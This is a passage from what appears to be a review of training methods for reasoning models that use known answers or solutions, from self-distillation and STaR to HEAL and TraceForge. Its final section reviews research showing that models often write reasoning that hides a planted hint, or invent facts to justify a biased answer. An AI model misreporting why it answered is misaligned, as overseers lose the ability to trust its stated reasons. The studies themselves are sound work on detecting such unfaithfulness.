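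Aₜ = log p_T(rₜ | x, s, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁) − log p_θ(rₜ | x, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

which is negative when the teacher finds the token less likely than the student does.

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) calculated this difference for fixed attempts by a small Qwen3 model, with a larger Qwen3 model as the teacher. In an attempt that ended in the right answer, the difference for the word "but" was −12.70 when the teacher had the solution, which means the teacher gave the word a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did. In an attempt that ended in a wrong answer, the teacher with the solution also gave "But wait" a lower probability than the student did, at a point where a second look might have helped. Without the solution, the same teacher tended to favor such words.

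A reader who knows from the solution that a line of reasoning works doesn't expect the next word to be "but". The student model doesn't have the solution to a new problem, so it still needs to notice when a line of reasoning fails.

### Early gains and later losses

Zhao and colleagues reported that self-distillation gave good results with little sampling. They compared it with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of attempts and favors those with the right answer. Self-distillation used one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000. Self-distillation raised Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy on three competitions from 37.1 to 43.4 percent, compared with 37.7 percent for GRPO. It raised Qwen3-8B's from 61.8 to 64.8 percent, compared with 64.0 percent for GRPO. These are the best scores during training. After the full 100 steps, Qwen3-8B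 was at 63.4 percent, and Qwen3-4B was back within 0.2 points of its starting score.

Kaur and colleagues got the opposite result when the students trained on long reasoning. All five of their models lost accuracy, by 0.8 to 6.4 points on the same three competitions. To check whether the solution caused the loss, they trained Qwen3-1.7B with the larger Qwen3-8B as its teacher. The student's accuracy rose from 37.2 to 39.2 percent when the teacher was given only the problem, but fell to 35.0 percent when the teacher was also given the solution. In both cases the student generated the attempts and had the same limit of 4,096 tokens during training, so neither another author's style nor that limit can explain the difference.

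They also varied how much of the solution the teacher received. A teacher given only the final answer did less damage than one given the full solution, and the student's responses stayed closer to their original length. This agrees with the write-up condition in Kim and colleagues' first test. The losses appeared mainly when the token limit was 32,000 or more. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000, the trained students did as well as before or better, because they finished sooner.

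Kim and colleagues found larger losses with a closely related method. When the teacher had the complete solution, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME24 fell by about 40 percent of its original value, while GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7 to 56.0 percent. When the teacher had only the short write-up, accuracy fell less but still ended below its starting point. So even a write-up that barely changes how a trace looks can do harm, perhaps because small corrections in the same direction add up over many updates.

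In one case, the trained student had to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits under two conditions on their sums. It correctly worked out that each column must add up to 9 and that the top row must add up to 8. It then counted ten choices for each column, did not apply the top-row condition, and answered 1,000. The student trained with GRPO kept checking the conditions and got the correct answer, 45.

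### Whether the gains come from the solution

In Zhao and colleagues' main experiments, the teacher had access to the solution and also had Qwen3's thinking mode switched on, while the student wrote its attempts with that mode off. In thinking mode, the model writes a long passage of reasoning before it responds. The teacher could therefore pass on the habits of long reasoning, with or without a solution.

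Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, tested the two differences separately. They gave the teacher the right solution, no solution, or the solution to a different problem, and switched its thinking on or off. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on three competitions at the best point in training.

| Teacher's thinking | Solution in the teacher's prompt | Student tested with thinking on | Student tested with thinking off |
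|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | – | 63.1 | 19.3 |
| On | Right one | 65.0 | 33.1 |
| On | None | 65.3 | 44.6 |
| On | From another problem | 65.1 | 33.2 |
| Off | Right one | 64.6 | 19.5 |
| Off | None | 64.5 | 20.4 |
| Off | From another problem | 64.9 | 19.1 |

The right solution was no better than a wrong one, and with a thinking teacher it was much worse than no solution in the last column. The large gains in that column depended on the teacher's thinking mode. With thinking off, students of a thinking teacher also wrote several times as much, and often produced the end-of-thinking marker when no thinking passage was open. They had apparently learned to think in the mode meant for direct answers.

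Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, reached a similar conclusion and also examined the teacher. On problems that Qwen3-8B had failed in all of 12 attempts, its new attempts were right 0 percent of the time without the solution and 58.6 percent with it. But when shown unfinished attempts that contained an error, the teachers recognized at most 25.5 percent as wrong, even with the solution. A teacher can therefore reach the right answer from a flawed attempt without finding the error, and its corrections may not point to the error.

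Giving the teacher a solution can still help the student, despite what these audits found. When both have thinking on, a teacher without the solution is identical to the student at the start and teaches it nothing, so any gain must come from what the solution adds. In that setting, Qiu and Agarwal found that the ordinary method lowered the students' accuracy by 1.9 to 3.6 points. A variant that discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes only from the solution raised it by 0.7 to 1.9 points.

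Some early gains also came from tests that resembled the training problems. Kim and colleagues point out that a chemistry dataset on which self-distillation did well has only six main types of question. A student can learn to answer these confidently without much search. An earlier programming evaluation used the same problems for training and testing. When Adhinarta and colleagues trained on one half of the problems and tested on the other, self-distillation lowered accuracy by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points for three models, while GRPO raised it by 2.6 to 4.9 points.

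Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is More Privileged Information Better?*, propose giving the teacher an outline of the solution instead of the full text. The outline lists what the problem gives, what it asks for, its constraints, and the steps in order, with the condition and result of each. It leaves out the final answer and the solution's wording. Students of three sizes averaged 43.1, 64.3 and 65.4 percent on the three competitions when the teacher had the outline, compared with 41.1, 61.7 and 63.6 percent when it had the full solution. A larger model wrote the outlines, so some of its ability may have reached the students through them. The comparison also lacks a teacher that saw only the problem, which was the most important control in the audits, and it uses the best checkpoint for each test.

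### How much of the harm comes from lost doubt

Kim and colleagues tried to isolate doubt by penalizing it directly. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with GRPO, without showing a solution to anyone, and changed the training signal for the ten words of doubt. If Aₜ is now the credit that GRPO gives to the token at position t, they replaced it for those words with

Ãₜ = min(Aₜ, −0.5)

so that training discouraged the words even in correct attempts. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under self-distillation. This is the best evidence that discouraging doubt causes harm by itself. It doesn't separate doubt from length, because the penalty reduced both.

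The earlier experiment with answer-blind traces that expressed no doubt also supports this. Training on those traces lowered a seven-billion-parameter model's AIME24 score by 20 points, while training on the solution-guided traces lowered the score of a model that size by about 35. If the two experiments are comparable, which is uncertain, suppressed doubt could account for somewhat more than half of the drop from solution-guided traces.

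Words of doubt seem to matter less than the changes of direction they accompany. Du and colleagues deleted phrases like "but wait" with almost no harm, but they left every change of direction in place. Traces written with the solution in view lose those changes too. Putting the words back doesn't restore the search. When Kim and colleagues asked a teacher with the complete solution to include as much uncertainty as possible, the average number of words of doubt in each of its own traces rose from 8.8 to 31.4, or about 10 per 1,000 tokens. Self-distillation with this prompt still caused a large loss of accuracy.

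In Kaur and colleagues' five students, words of doubt became only slightly rarer relative to length. Backtracking words fell from 6.45 to 6.29 per 1,000 tokens, and checking words from 1.63 to 1.35. These changes look too small to explain the losses unless they reflect a larger change in how the models search, and Kaur and colleagues say they have not established a cause. In *Steering the Teacher*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) intervened on the teacher's internal states. This returned reconsideration in the students to its original level and gave better accuracy than ordinary self-distillation. But they also suppressed a second fault, in which students cite a reference solution they don't have, so the improvement could come from either change.

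In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the writer had only the final answer. Deleting the line that first stated it undid most of the damage from the early-answer traces. Since a deletion can't restore doubt, lost doubt can't be the main cause of that damage. A writer with only the answer seems to do harm mostly by stating it too soon, while a writer with the whole solution seems to do harm mostly by leaving out the search. It is unclear how much of the harm from leaving out the search is due only to the traces being shorter. Testing this would require short traces that still include search, and traces as long as unaided ones that never change direction.

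## Training methods that try to use the known answer without the damage

Hiding the answer from the writer avoids the damage, but it leaves no training text for problems the writer can't solve, and a student may have the most to learn from those. Several research groups have therefore still shown the writer the answer, but changed when the writer sees it, what the writer has to produce, or which of the resulting texts are used for training.

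### Supplying the answer after a failure

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on its own rationales. Given a few worked examples in its prompt (ten for CommonsenseQA), GPT-J wrote a rationale and an answer for every training question. The researchers kept the rationales that ended in the right answer. For each question GPT-J got wrong, they marked the correct answer in the prompt and asked again. If the new rationale reached that answer, they added it to the training set without the mark, as if GPT-J had written it unaided. They then fine-tuned the original GPT-J on the whole set, had the fine-tuned model attempt all the questions again, and repeated these steps until accuracy stopped rising.

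| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, worked examples in the prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| Loop without the marked answers | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| Loop with the marked answers | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On GSM8K, the model trained with the marked answers solved about eight more of the 1,319 test problems than the one trained without them, but it also trained for twelve more rounds. The benefit was clearer when GPT-J learned to add long numbers. It learned several lengths at once with the marked answers, whereas without them it generally had to master sums of one length before it could start on the next.

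Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling more varied attempts by adding randomness, without showing the model the answer. This produced more right answers from wrong reasoning, and the resulting models did worse than those from the loop without marked answers. For GPT-J, showing the answer was therefore a better way to get more training texts.

When Lee and colleagues added answer-conditioned traces for failed problems to Qwen3-8B's training set, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 4 points. GPT-J had much more left to learn than Qwen3-8B. It could solve almost none of the GSM8K problems, so nearly any sensible derivation was better than what it would have written. Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, already solved 95 percent of MATH-500, so it had little to learn from the new traces, and they could disrupt reasoning that already worked. The invented example of a weak and a strong model learning from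 the same informed writer shows the same pattern.

Room to improve can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had much more of it than Qwen3-8B and still did slightly worse with the added traces than without them. Answer-conditioned texts also made up a smaller share of GPT-J's final training set, about 4 percent on GSM8K and 10 percent on CommonsenseQA, compared with more than a quarter for each of the two newer models. And CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test, where a model loses little by naming its answer early.

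### Rewarding explanations that a student can follow

The STaR loop accepts any text that ends in the right answer. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, instead trained a teacher to write explanations that another model could have produced and could use. The teacher sees the question x and a solution s, and writes an explanation r that connects them. A student model then receives the question followed by the explanation. The reward has a part for how well the student can now predict the solution:

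U = avgₖ log p_S(sₖ | x, r, s₁, …, sₖ₋₁) + α minₖ log p_S(sₖ | x, r, s₁, …, sₖ₋₁)

where p_S is the student's probability for each token of the solution and α is a weight. An explanation that merely repeated the solution would score very well on this. The reward therefore includes a penalty for words that make sense only to someone who has seen the solution. At each position t of the explanation, let

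Dₜ = KL( p_T(· | x, s, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁) ‖ p_S(· | x, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁) )

be the distance between the predictions of the teacher, which has the solution, and those of the student, which doesn't. The penalty and the full reward are

N = avgₜ Dₜ + α maxₜ Dₜ

reward = U − λN

with λ setting the strength of the penalty. The minimum and maximum stop a long, easy explanation from hiding one impossible step in its average. Without them and the averaging, and with λ = 1, this would be the lower bound on the log-probability of the right answer given earlier. A teacher that maximized that bound perfectly would write samples from the student's posterior, so the reward pushes the teacher towards texts the student might have written on its way to the solution.

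The teacher had seven billion parameters and learned from about 17,000 mathematics and programming problems. Cetin and colleagues had it explain all of them, then fine-tuned students on the unedited explanations. For comparison, they used traces for the same problems written by DeepSeek-R1, which is nearly a hundred times larger, and cleaned up by another model. The table gives percent accuracy.

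| Student | Training texts | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 10.0 | 74.2 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | R1 traces | 20.0 | 82.0 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Teacher's explanations | 23.3 | 82.8 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | R1 traces | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Teacher's explanations | 66.7 | 93.4 | 59.6 |

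On AIME, each student solved only one more problem with the explanations than with R1's traces, so it is safer to conclude that the two were about equally good. That is still notable for a small model that was given every solution.

The difference looks larger in a comparison with a teacher of the same size. Cetin and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model by ordinary reinforcement learning, without showing it solutions, and used its traces to prepare a student for further reinforcement learning. The student averaged 38.6 percent on the three tests, or 43.9 percent if another model had edited the traces. When prepared with the explanations instead, it averaged 50.5 percent. But the explaining teacher had first been fine-tuned briefly on an open collection of R1 traces, and the ordinary teacher apparently had not, so some of the difference may come from R1.

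The most informative experiment used the teacher before its reinforcement learning. The teacher wrote sixteen explanations for each problem. The researchers ranked these by reward and trained a separate student on the explanations at each rank. The correlation between rank and student accuracy was above 0.89. All sixteen students learned from the same problems and the same teacher, which always saw the solution, so explanations written with equal knowledge can differ a lot in how well they train a student. The top-ranked set alone produced 90 percent of the improvement from R1's traces. Selecting among explanations written with the answer known may therefore achieve much of what training the teacher does.

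### Measuring how far a trace leans on the answer

Peng and colleagues proposed three measures of how much a trace depends on the answer. They studied open-ended requests, where the "answer" a is an existing full response, and a model has to write the reasoning r that leads from the request x to a.

*Lexical anchoring* is the share of the response's own vocabulary that the trace repeats:

A_lex = Σ_w idf(w) min(n_r(w), n_a(w)) / Σ_w idf(w) n_a(w)

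The sums cover the content words that occur in the response but not in the request. Here n_r(w) and n_a(w) count how often word w occurs in the trace and in the response, and idf(w) gives rarer words more weight.

*Trajectory anchoring* is the reduction in uncertainty about each next word that comes from seeing the response:

A_traj = (1/T) Σₜ [ H(p(· | x, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)) − H(p(· | x, a, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)) ]

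where T is the length of the trace and H is entropy. To save computation, the researchers estimated it at five points in each trace.

*Probabilistic anchoring* reverses the direction and measures how much the finished trace helps to predict the response:

A_prob = [ ℓ(a | x, r) − ℓ(a | x) ] / [ −ℓ(a | x) ]

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token, and values outside the range from 0 to 1 are set to the nearer end. If the response costs 2 bits per token given only the request, and 1.5 bits after the trace, the score is 0.25. Good reasoning also makes its conclusion easier to predict, so a score above zero isn't a fault in itself. Peng and colleagues therefore rescaled all three measures, with answer-blind traces setting the low end and the middle of the four methods below set to about 50.

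| Instruction to the writer | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

As described earlier, both instructions to hide the answer raised trajectory anchoring. Peng and colleagues compare this to Daniel Wegner's theory of ironic mental processes. In that theory, people who try not to think of a white bear think of it more because they have to keep checking whether they are thinking of it.

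The entropy scores don't test that explanation, and there is a simpler one. The less of the response a trace has revealed, the more information seeing the response adds about the next word, so trajectory anchoring could rise without any extra checking by the model.

The increase is also fragile. On Qwen3-8B, which is larger than the model used for the main measurements, trajectory anchoring rose only from 49.6 to 50.8, or to 50.4 with threats. Peng and colleagues report in an appendix that an earlier entropy measure seemed to show the same effect, but the effect was no longer robust when they compared the traces with a new set of answer-blind ones. The benefit of the outline was more robust. On Qwen3-8B, the outline lowered trajectory anchoring to 43.4 and probabilistic anchoring from 52.7 to 35.2.

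### Writing an outline first

To produce the outline, the writer lists the reasoning steps, giving each a label, such as planning, inference, evaluation or backtracking, and a short description that leaves out the result. For example, it might write "calculate the ratio" but not the value 0.5. It then writes the full trace from this outline. The method is meant to focus the writer on the structure of the argument instead of forbidding it to mention the conclusion. However, the writer still sees the response when writing both the outline and the trace, and the paper's mathematical limit on leaked information covers only what passes through the outline.

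Writers sometimes omitted labels or put results into the outline, so Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned a writer to follow the format. The table gives scores for Qwen3-8B after training on each kind of trace. MultiChallenge tests multi-turn conversations.

| Traces | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Neutral | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
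| Answer hidden until the end | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| The same, with threats | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Outline first | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Outline first, fine-tuned writer | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

The instruction to hide the answer helped a little on ArenaHard and did harm in longer conversations. Outlines helped on every test.

The fall on AIME from 70.0 to 33.3 can't support Peng and colleagues' interpretation that rationalized traces actively teach bad reasoning. Every student in the comparison learned from answer-conditioned traces, so nobody knows how far the score would have fallen for a student trained on answer-blind traces for the same requests. The 100,000 training requests came from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and lacked mathematics of this difficulty. Fine-tuning on so much unrelated text from a different model could lower scores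 on competition mathematics whether or not that model had seen the answers. The differences among the trained students are better evidence, because only the traces changed. In that comparison, the best outline method recovers 11 of the 37 points lost.

The ArenaHard comparison described earlier, with 16,000 requests, included answer-blind reasoning, which scored 45.2 against 44.0 for the neutral traces. The outline raised the score to 48.2, and the fine-tuned writer raised it to 55.1. When the teacher wrote three answer-blind attempts and chose the best, the score reached only 46.7. The methods ranked in the same order with a second teacher. The answer-blind students apparently learned from different final responses as well as different reasoning, so their scores are less comparable with the others. The neutral and outline students learned from the same responses, so the 4.2-point difference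 between them must come from the traces.

### Repairing an attempt where it went wrong

*HEAL* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lets the teacher begin without the answer even on problems it can't solve. The teacher, Qwen3-32B, first attempted each of 919 past AIME problems 30 times. If fewer than 15 attempts succeeded, it tried again with the answer in its prompt. If at most one succeeded, the researchers also took ten of the failed attempts and looked for the step, within the first third of each, where the teacher's uncertainty rose most sharply. They cut the attempt just before that step, supplied the answer, and had the teacher continue from there, so the resulting text opens with reasoning written without the answer.

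They then filtered all the answer-conditioned texts. For each step sₜ, they computed

Rₜ = PPL(sₜ | x, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) / ( −log p(a | x, s₁, …, sₜ) + ε )

where PPL is perplexity under the teacher, a is the right answer and ε is 0.01. The ratio is high when a step is surprising and the answer is nearly certain once it has appeared, as when a text abruptly announces the result. With invented numbers, a routine step of perplexity 1.5 that leaves the answer at 5 nats has a ratio of about 0.3. A step of perplexity 6 that leaves it at 0.05 nats has a ratio of 100. Each text's score is its highest ratio, ignoring the last two steps, where stating the answer is normal. The researchers discarded the fifth of the texts with the highest scores.

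The filter will reject some good texts and accept some bad ones. A real insight is also surprising and makes the answer clear. Once a derivation has reached its answer, the denominator stays close to zero, so the filter could throw out the whole text because a later check is worded slightly unusually.

The table gives percent accuracy for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The averages cover AIME 2024 and four other tests. The averages for the two reduced versions are calculated from the published scores.

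| Training | AIME 2024 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2 | 40.6 |
| Answer-blind traces, same sampling budget | 34.2 | 51.1 |
| Answer-blind traces, easy to hard | 36.5 | 51.7 |
| HEAL without repaired attempts | 42.3 | 54.4 |
| HEAL without the filter | 42.1 | 54.2 |
| HEAL | 54.0 | 58.9 |

Even without the filter, adding answer-conditioned texts for hard problems worked better than the answer-blind methods, although such texts made up 39 percent of the full training set. Lee and colleagues found the opposite. HEAL's student was an older model without long reasoning and learned from a stronger teacher, so it had much more to gain from the hard problems than Qwen3-8B had from its own traces. HEAL also trained in three stages and introduced the answer-conditioned texts only after the ordinary ones. Mixing all the texts from the start lowered the AIME score to 43.3.

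To check whether the filter removed bad reasoning, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge 30 texts of each kind. It found invalid reasoning or reliance on the given answer in 1 of the answer-blind texts, 8 of the repaired texts before filtering, 3 of the repaired texts after filtering, and 17 of the texts the filter had rejected. The filter picks out bad texts much more often than random selection would, but 13 of the 30 rejected texts were acceptable. The fall from 8 to 3 may be partly due to chance, because if the rejected repaired texts were bad as often as rejected texts overall, removing them would leave about 6 bad texts in 30.

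### Learning from reasoning that came before its answer

An ordinary model with the answer in its prompt has to guess what reasoning without the answer would look like. A masked diffusion model can instead fill in the reasoning before a fixed answer. A model that Horvitz and colleagues trained on such reasoning scored about the same as one trained on the human GSM8K solutions (66.1 percent against 64.6). They did not train a model on correct solutions that the diffusion model produced without being given the answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether fixing the answer was better than leaving it out.

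The two students did differ in one unexpected way. Both could stop reasoning once their confidence in the answer passed a threshold. With the same threshold, accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, to 64.7 percent, for the student trained on filled-in reasoning, but by 10.5 points, to 54.1 percent, for the student trained on human solutions. The student trained on filled-in reasoning may have had better-calibrated confidence, or it may have reached its answers earlier and needed the remaining text less. It also stopped somewhat later on average, which would protect its accuracy.

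In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained an ordinary language model on reasoning traces that were written before their answers. Wang took 10,000 conversations with Qwen3.8-Max, removed the reasoning, and fine-tuned a generator from the same model family to restore it from everything else, including the answer. A perfect generator would learn which reasoning Qwen3.8-Max writes before each answer, and would therefore sample from that model's posterior over reasoning given the rest of the conversation. Wang then trained a critic to distinguish genuine traces from generated ones, and trained the generator for five rounds to produce traces that the critic would classify as genuine.

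TraceForge is meant to supply reasoning for answers from models whose developers don't release the full reasoning. Wang trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on 5,000 steps from programming sessions of Anthropic's Fable 5, changing only the reasoning. A second set used answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, with reasoning from either TraceForge or another method, Trace Inversion. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed.

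| Answers | Reasoning | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Fable 5's own | 64.6 | 52.4 |
| Fable 5 | TraceForge | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Trace Inversion | 3.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | TraceForge | 59.2 | 60.1 |

Both methods used the same GPT-6.1 Sol answers, but one produced a usable student and the other produced a student that often repeated itself endlessly. This is an extreme case of the spread Cetin and colleagues found among their ranked explanations. According to Wang, the failed traces often restated the answer instead of deriving it, and were written in a generic voice that no Qwen model uses.

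The advantage over Fable 5's own reasoning is less certain. Each score comes from one training run, and the HumanEval+ difference is six problems. The student trained on Fable 5's reasoning scored 66.5 percent partway through training, dropped to 33.5, and recovered to 64.6, so the comparison depends heavily on when training stopped. On MBPP+, the TraceForge student led at every checkpoint. The Fable 5 traces came from a public collection, and if they include summaries in place of full reasoning, the baseline is weaker than it seems. Wang attributes the gain to the familiar style, which would fit the earlier finding that paraphrased human solutions are better training data than the originals.

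Wang also had GPT-6.1 Sol estimate how likely each trace was to be genuine. Real traces averaged 0.66, and generated traces that the critic had picked from four candidates averaged 0.82. Because the imitations scored higher than the originals, the estimate probably reflects typical mannerisms, and it does not measure whether the reasoning is correct.

### What each method adds

| Method | Addition to answer-conditioning | Closest comparison without it | Difference (points) |
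|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Answer shown only after a failure | Same loop, no answers shown | +3.7 CommonsenseQA, +0.6 GSM8K |
| Reinforcement-learned teacher | Reward for steps a student finds natural | Edited R1 traces (7B student) | +0.8 MATH-500, +4.6 GPQA-Diamond |
| Outline first | Plan without results | Ordinary answer-blind traces | +3.0 ArenaHard |
| HEAL | Unaided start, filter, staged training | Answer-blind traces, same sampling budget | +7.8 average of five tests |
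| Diffusion model | Answer fixed in its final place | Human solutions | +1.5 GSM8K |
| TraceForge | Practice on reasoning that came first | Fable 5's own reasoning | +3.7 HumanEval+, +7.1 MBPP+ |

The new method does better in every comparison, but the sizes of the gains aren't comparable with one another. Only the STaR comparison comes close to changing only access to the answer. The others also change the writer, the set of problems or the final responses.

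Most of the additions bring the writer closer to the posterior over rationales given the answer. The reward penalizes steps that a student who doesn't know the answer wouldn't take, the diffusion model conditions on the answer directly, and TraceForge imitates reasoning that led to its answers. HEAL keeps part of an unaided attempt. TRICE relies on unaided attempts and comes closest, but it gets nothing new from a problem that the model never solves.

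### Using the remedies with human annotators

None of these groups tried its method on people. The easiest change to copy is when the answer is shown. Annotators could attempt each question unaided, with their working saved, and receive the answer only if they fail or get stuck. They would then continue from the last step they trust, as HEAL's teacher does. This would take more time per question but preserve some real search. It also fits well with Lee and colleagues' experiment, in which an instruction to derive first reduced the harm.

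Annotators could also write an outline that leaves out the results before writing the full explanation. A mathematician who did this when writing up a finished proof might explain why a step was worth trying, which the MATH solutions tend to omit. But the outline would still follow the route that worked, because the mathematician already knows it.

Filters don't require the writer's cooperation. A developer could collect several explanations of each question, discard any with a step that a student model finds too improbable, and keep the one from which the model best predicts the solution. The ranking experiment suggests that this could help a great deal. But style also affects how probable a model finds human prose, so a filter based on perplexity may reject good explanations in unfamiliar wording. Trajectory anchoring should be less affected, because it compares a model's predictions for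 the same text with and without the answer, which cancels out much of the effect of style. HEAL's filter ignores the last two steps, so it can't score a one-sentence e-SNLI explanation.

A more radical option is to ask people only for answers or finished solutions and have a model write the reasoning. The reinforcement-learned teacher already works this way. Replacing human explanations like those in CoS-E might lose little. When Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowd workers to rank rationales for the same questions, the workers were 74 percent more likely to prefer GPT-J's rationales to the human ones from CoS-E.

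A generator like TraceForge's could in principle learn from think-aloud recordings how people's searches lead to their answers, then reconstruct a plausible search behind an expert's written solution. It would need recordings of far more problems than the collections described earlier contain.

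## Whether such training makes models misreport why they answered

Researchers judged the methods above almost entirely by how well the students answered. A student could answer well and still write down a reason other than the one that led to its answer. To detect this, a researcher needs evidence of what led to the answer besides the student's own account.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a model misreports its reasons by supplying the cause of its answer themselves. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A), then asked a new question. One such question was whether a sentence about Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" is plausible. With ordinary examples, a model reasoned that Rooney plays soccer and that the eighteen is part of a soccer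 field, and correctly answered that the sentence is plausible. When the correct option in every example was (A), it wrote that the phrase probably belongs to American football or golf and chose (A), which was "implausible". Across 13 reasoning tasks, biases like this lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations for biased answers and found only one that mentioned the bias.

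Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, counted only the questions on which a hint changed the answer. If M(x) is the model's answer to question x, and h is a hint that points to option B, a question counts when

M(x) ≠ B and M(x + h) = B.

The score is the share of these switched answers whose reasoning says the hint influenced the answer. Reasoning that only repeats the hint doesn't count. In one question about Native American cultures, the right answer is Mississippian, and the hint is that a Stanford professor thinks it is Hohokam. One response argued that Mississippian fits best but then deferred to the professor. Another attributed the culture's temple mounds to the Hohokam and never mentioned the professor. Both responses answered Hohokam, but only the first counts as disclosing the hint's influence.

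The hints typically changed 10 to 30 percent of the models' answers, but randomness or small differences in wording also changed 1 to 5 percent. Some of the switches counted in the test may therefore have had nothing to do with the hint, and a faithful explanation of those would not mention it. The test also covers only the influence that the researcher planted, so an explanation that mentions the professor can still misreport other reasons for the answer.

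Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. R1 had scored 59 percent in Chua and Evans's test with the professor, so a model's disclosure rate can differ between hints.

### Changing the reasoning or reversing the question

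A second kind of test changes the reasoning but not the question. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer at once, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue. In the milk problem, an experimenter could change 68 − 18 = 50 to 68 − 18 = 40. A model that relied on this line would then calculate 190 gallons, 166 sold and an answer of $581. If the model still answered $616 without correcting the line, it must have got that answer some other way.

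How much a model relied on its reasoning depended heavily on the task. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the model gave a different answer with reasoning than without it more than 60 percent of the time. On three tests of elementary science, the same model's answer changed less than 10 percent of the time. On most tasks, larger models relied on their reasoning less.

Arcuschin and colleagues asked each question both ways around, as with the river and the salt flat, without planting hints or editing traces. They sampled ten responses to each version and flagged a pair when accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors followed a general lean toward yes or no in that group of questions. In many flagged pairs, the model changed its facts to suit the answer. It might give a film one release date when asked whether that film came out before another,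 and a different date when asked the reverse.

Letting models answer "N/A" slightly reduced the problem for most of them. When the researchers sampled many more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76 percent of the flagged pairs still met the criteria. But the test can only detect unfaithfulness that produces a contradiction. A model that answered both versions correctly for a reason it didn't give would pass, so Arcuschin and colleagues treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

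They also found misreporting in mathematics, where models sometimes reached a correct answer to a hard problem through a plainly illogical step and presented the result as proved. When they showed the same model that step in a separate conversation, it classified it as illogical. This resembles what a writer who already knew the answer might do, although nobody had given these models the answer.

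### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

In a fourth test, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* used *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, to predict the final answer from the activations at the last token before the reasoning began. On most tasks the probes reached an AUC of about 0.9. This means that, given one question the model will answer yes and another it will answer no, the probe gives the yes a higher score about 90 percent of the time.

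The probe might only be detecting a first impression that the reasoning then checks, so the researchers tested whether the early signal affects the answer. They pushed the activations in the direction the probe had found, which reversed more than half of the answers. When the push led to a wrong answer, some traces contained made-up facts that supported it, and others contained true facts but a conclusion that didn't follow from them. In these cases, the written reasons differed from what the researchers knew had caused the answer.

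An answer that a probe can read early still isn't proof of a false report, since post-hoc reasoning can be accurate.

### Why the tests can disagree

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, separate three requirements that these tests tend to run together. Write P for the prompt, C for the reasoning and A for the answer. The reasoning is *sufficient* if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so that H(A | C) is low. It is *complete* if the prompt has nothing to add once the reasoning is known:

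I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.

Reasoning is *necessary* if changing it would change the answer. Lanham and colleagues test this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. Reasoning is incomplete if it omits a hint that changed the answer. Reasoning can meet any one of these requirements and fail the others.

Jia and colleagues compared two models on graduate-level science questions with hints, again using only the answers that the hints had changed. Four other models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Qwen3-8B did so in 89.4 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3 percent. The researchers then measured necessity by how much the answer probabilities moved when the model could no longer see its reasoning:

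D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) ).

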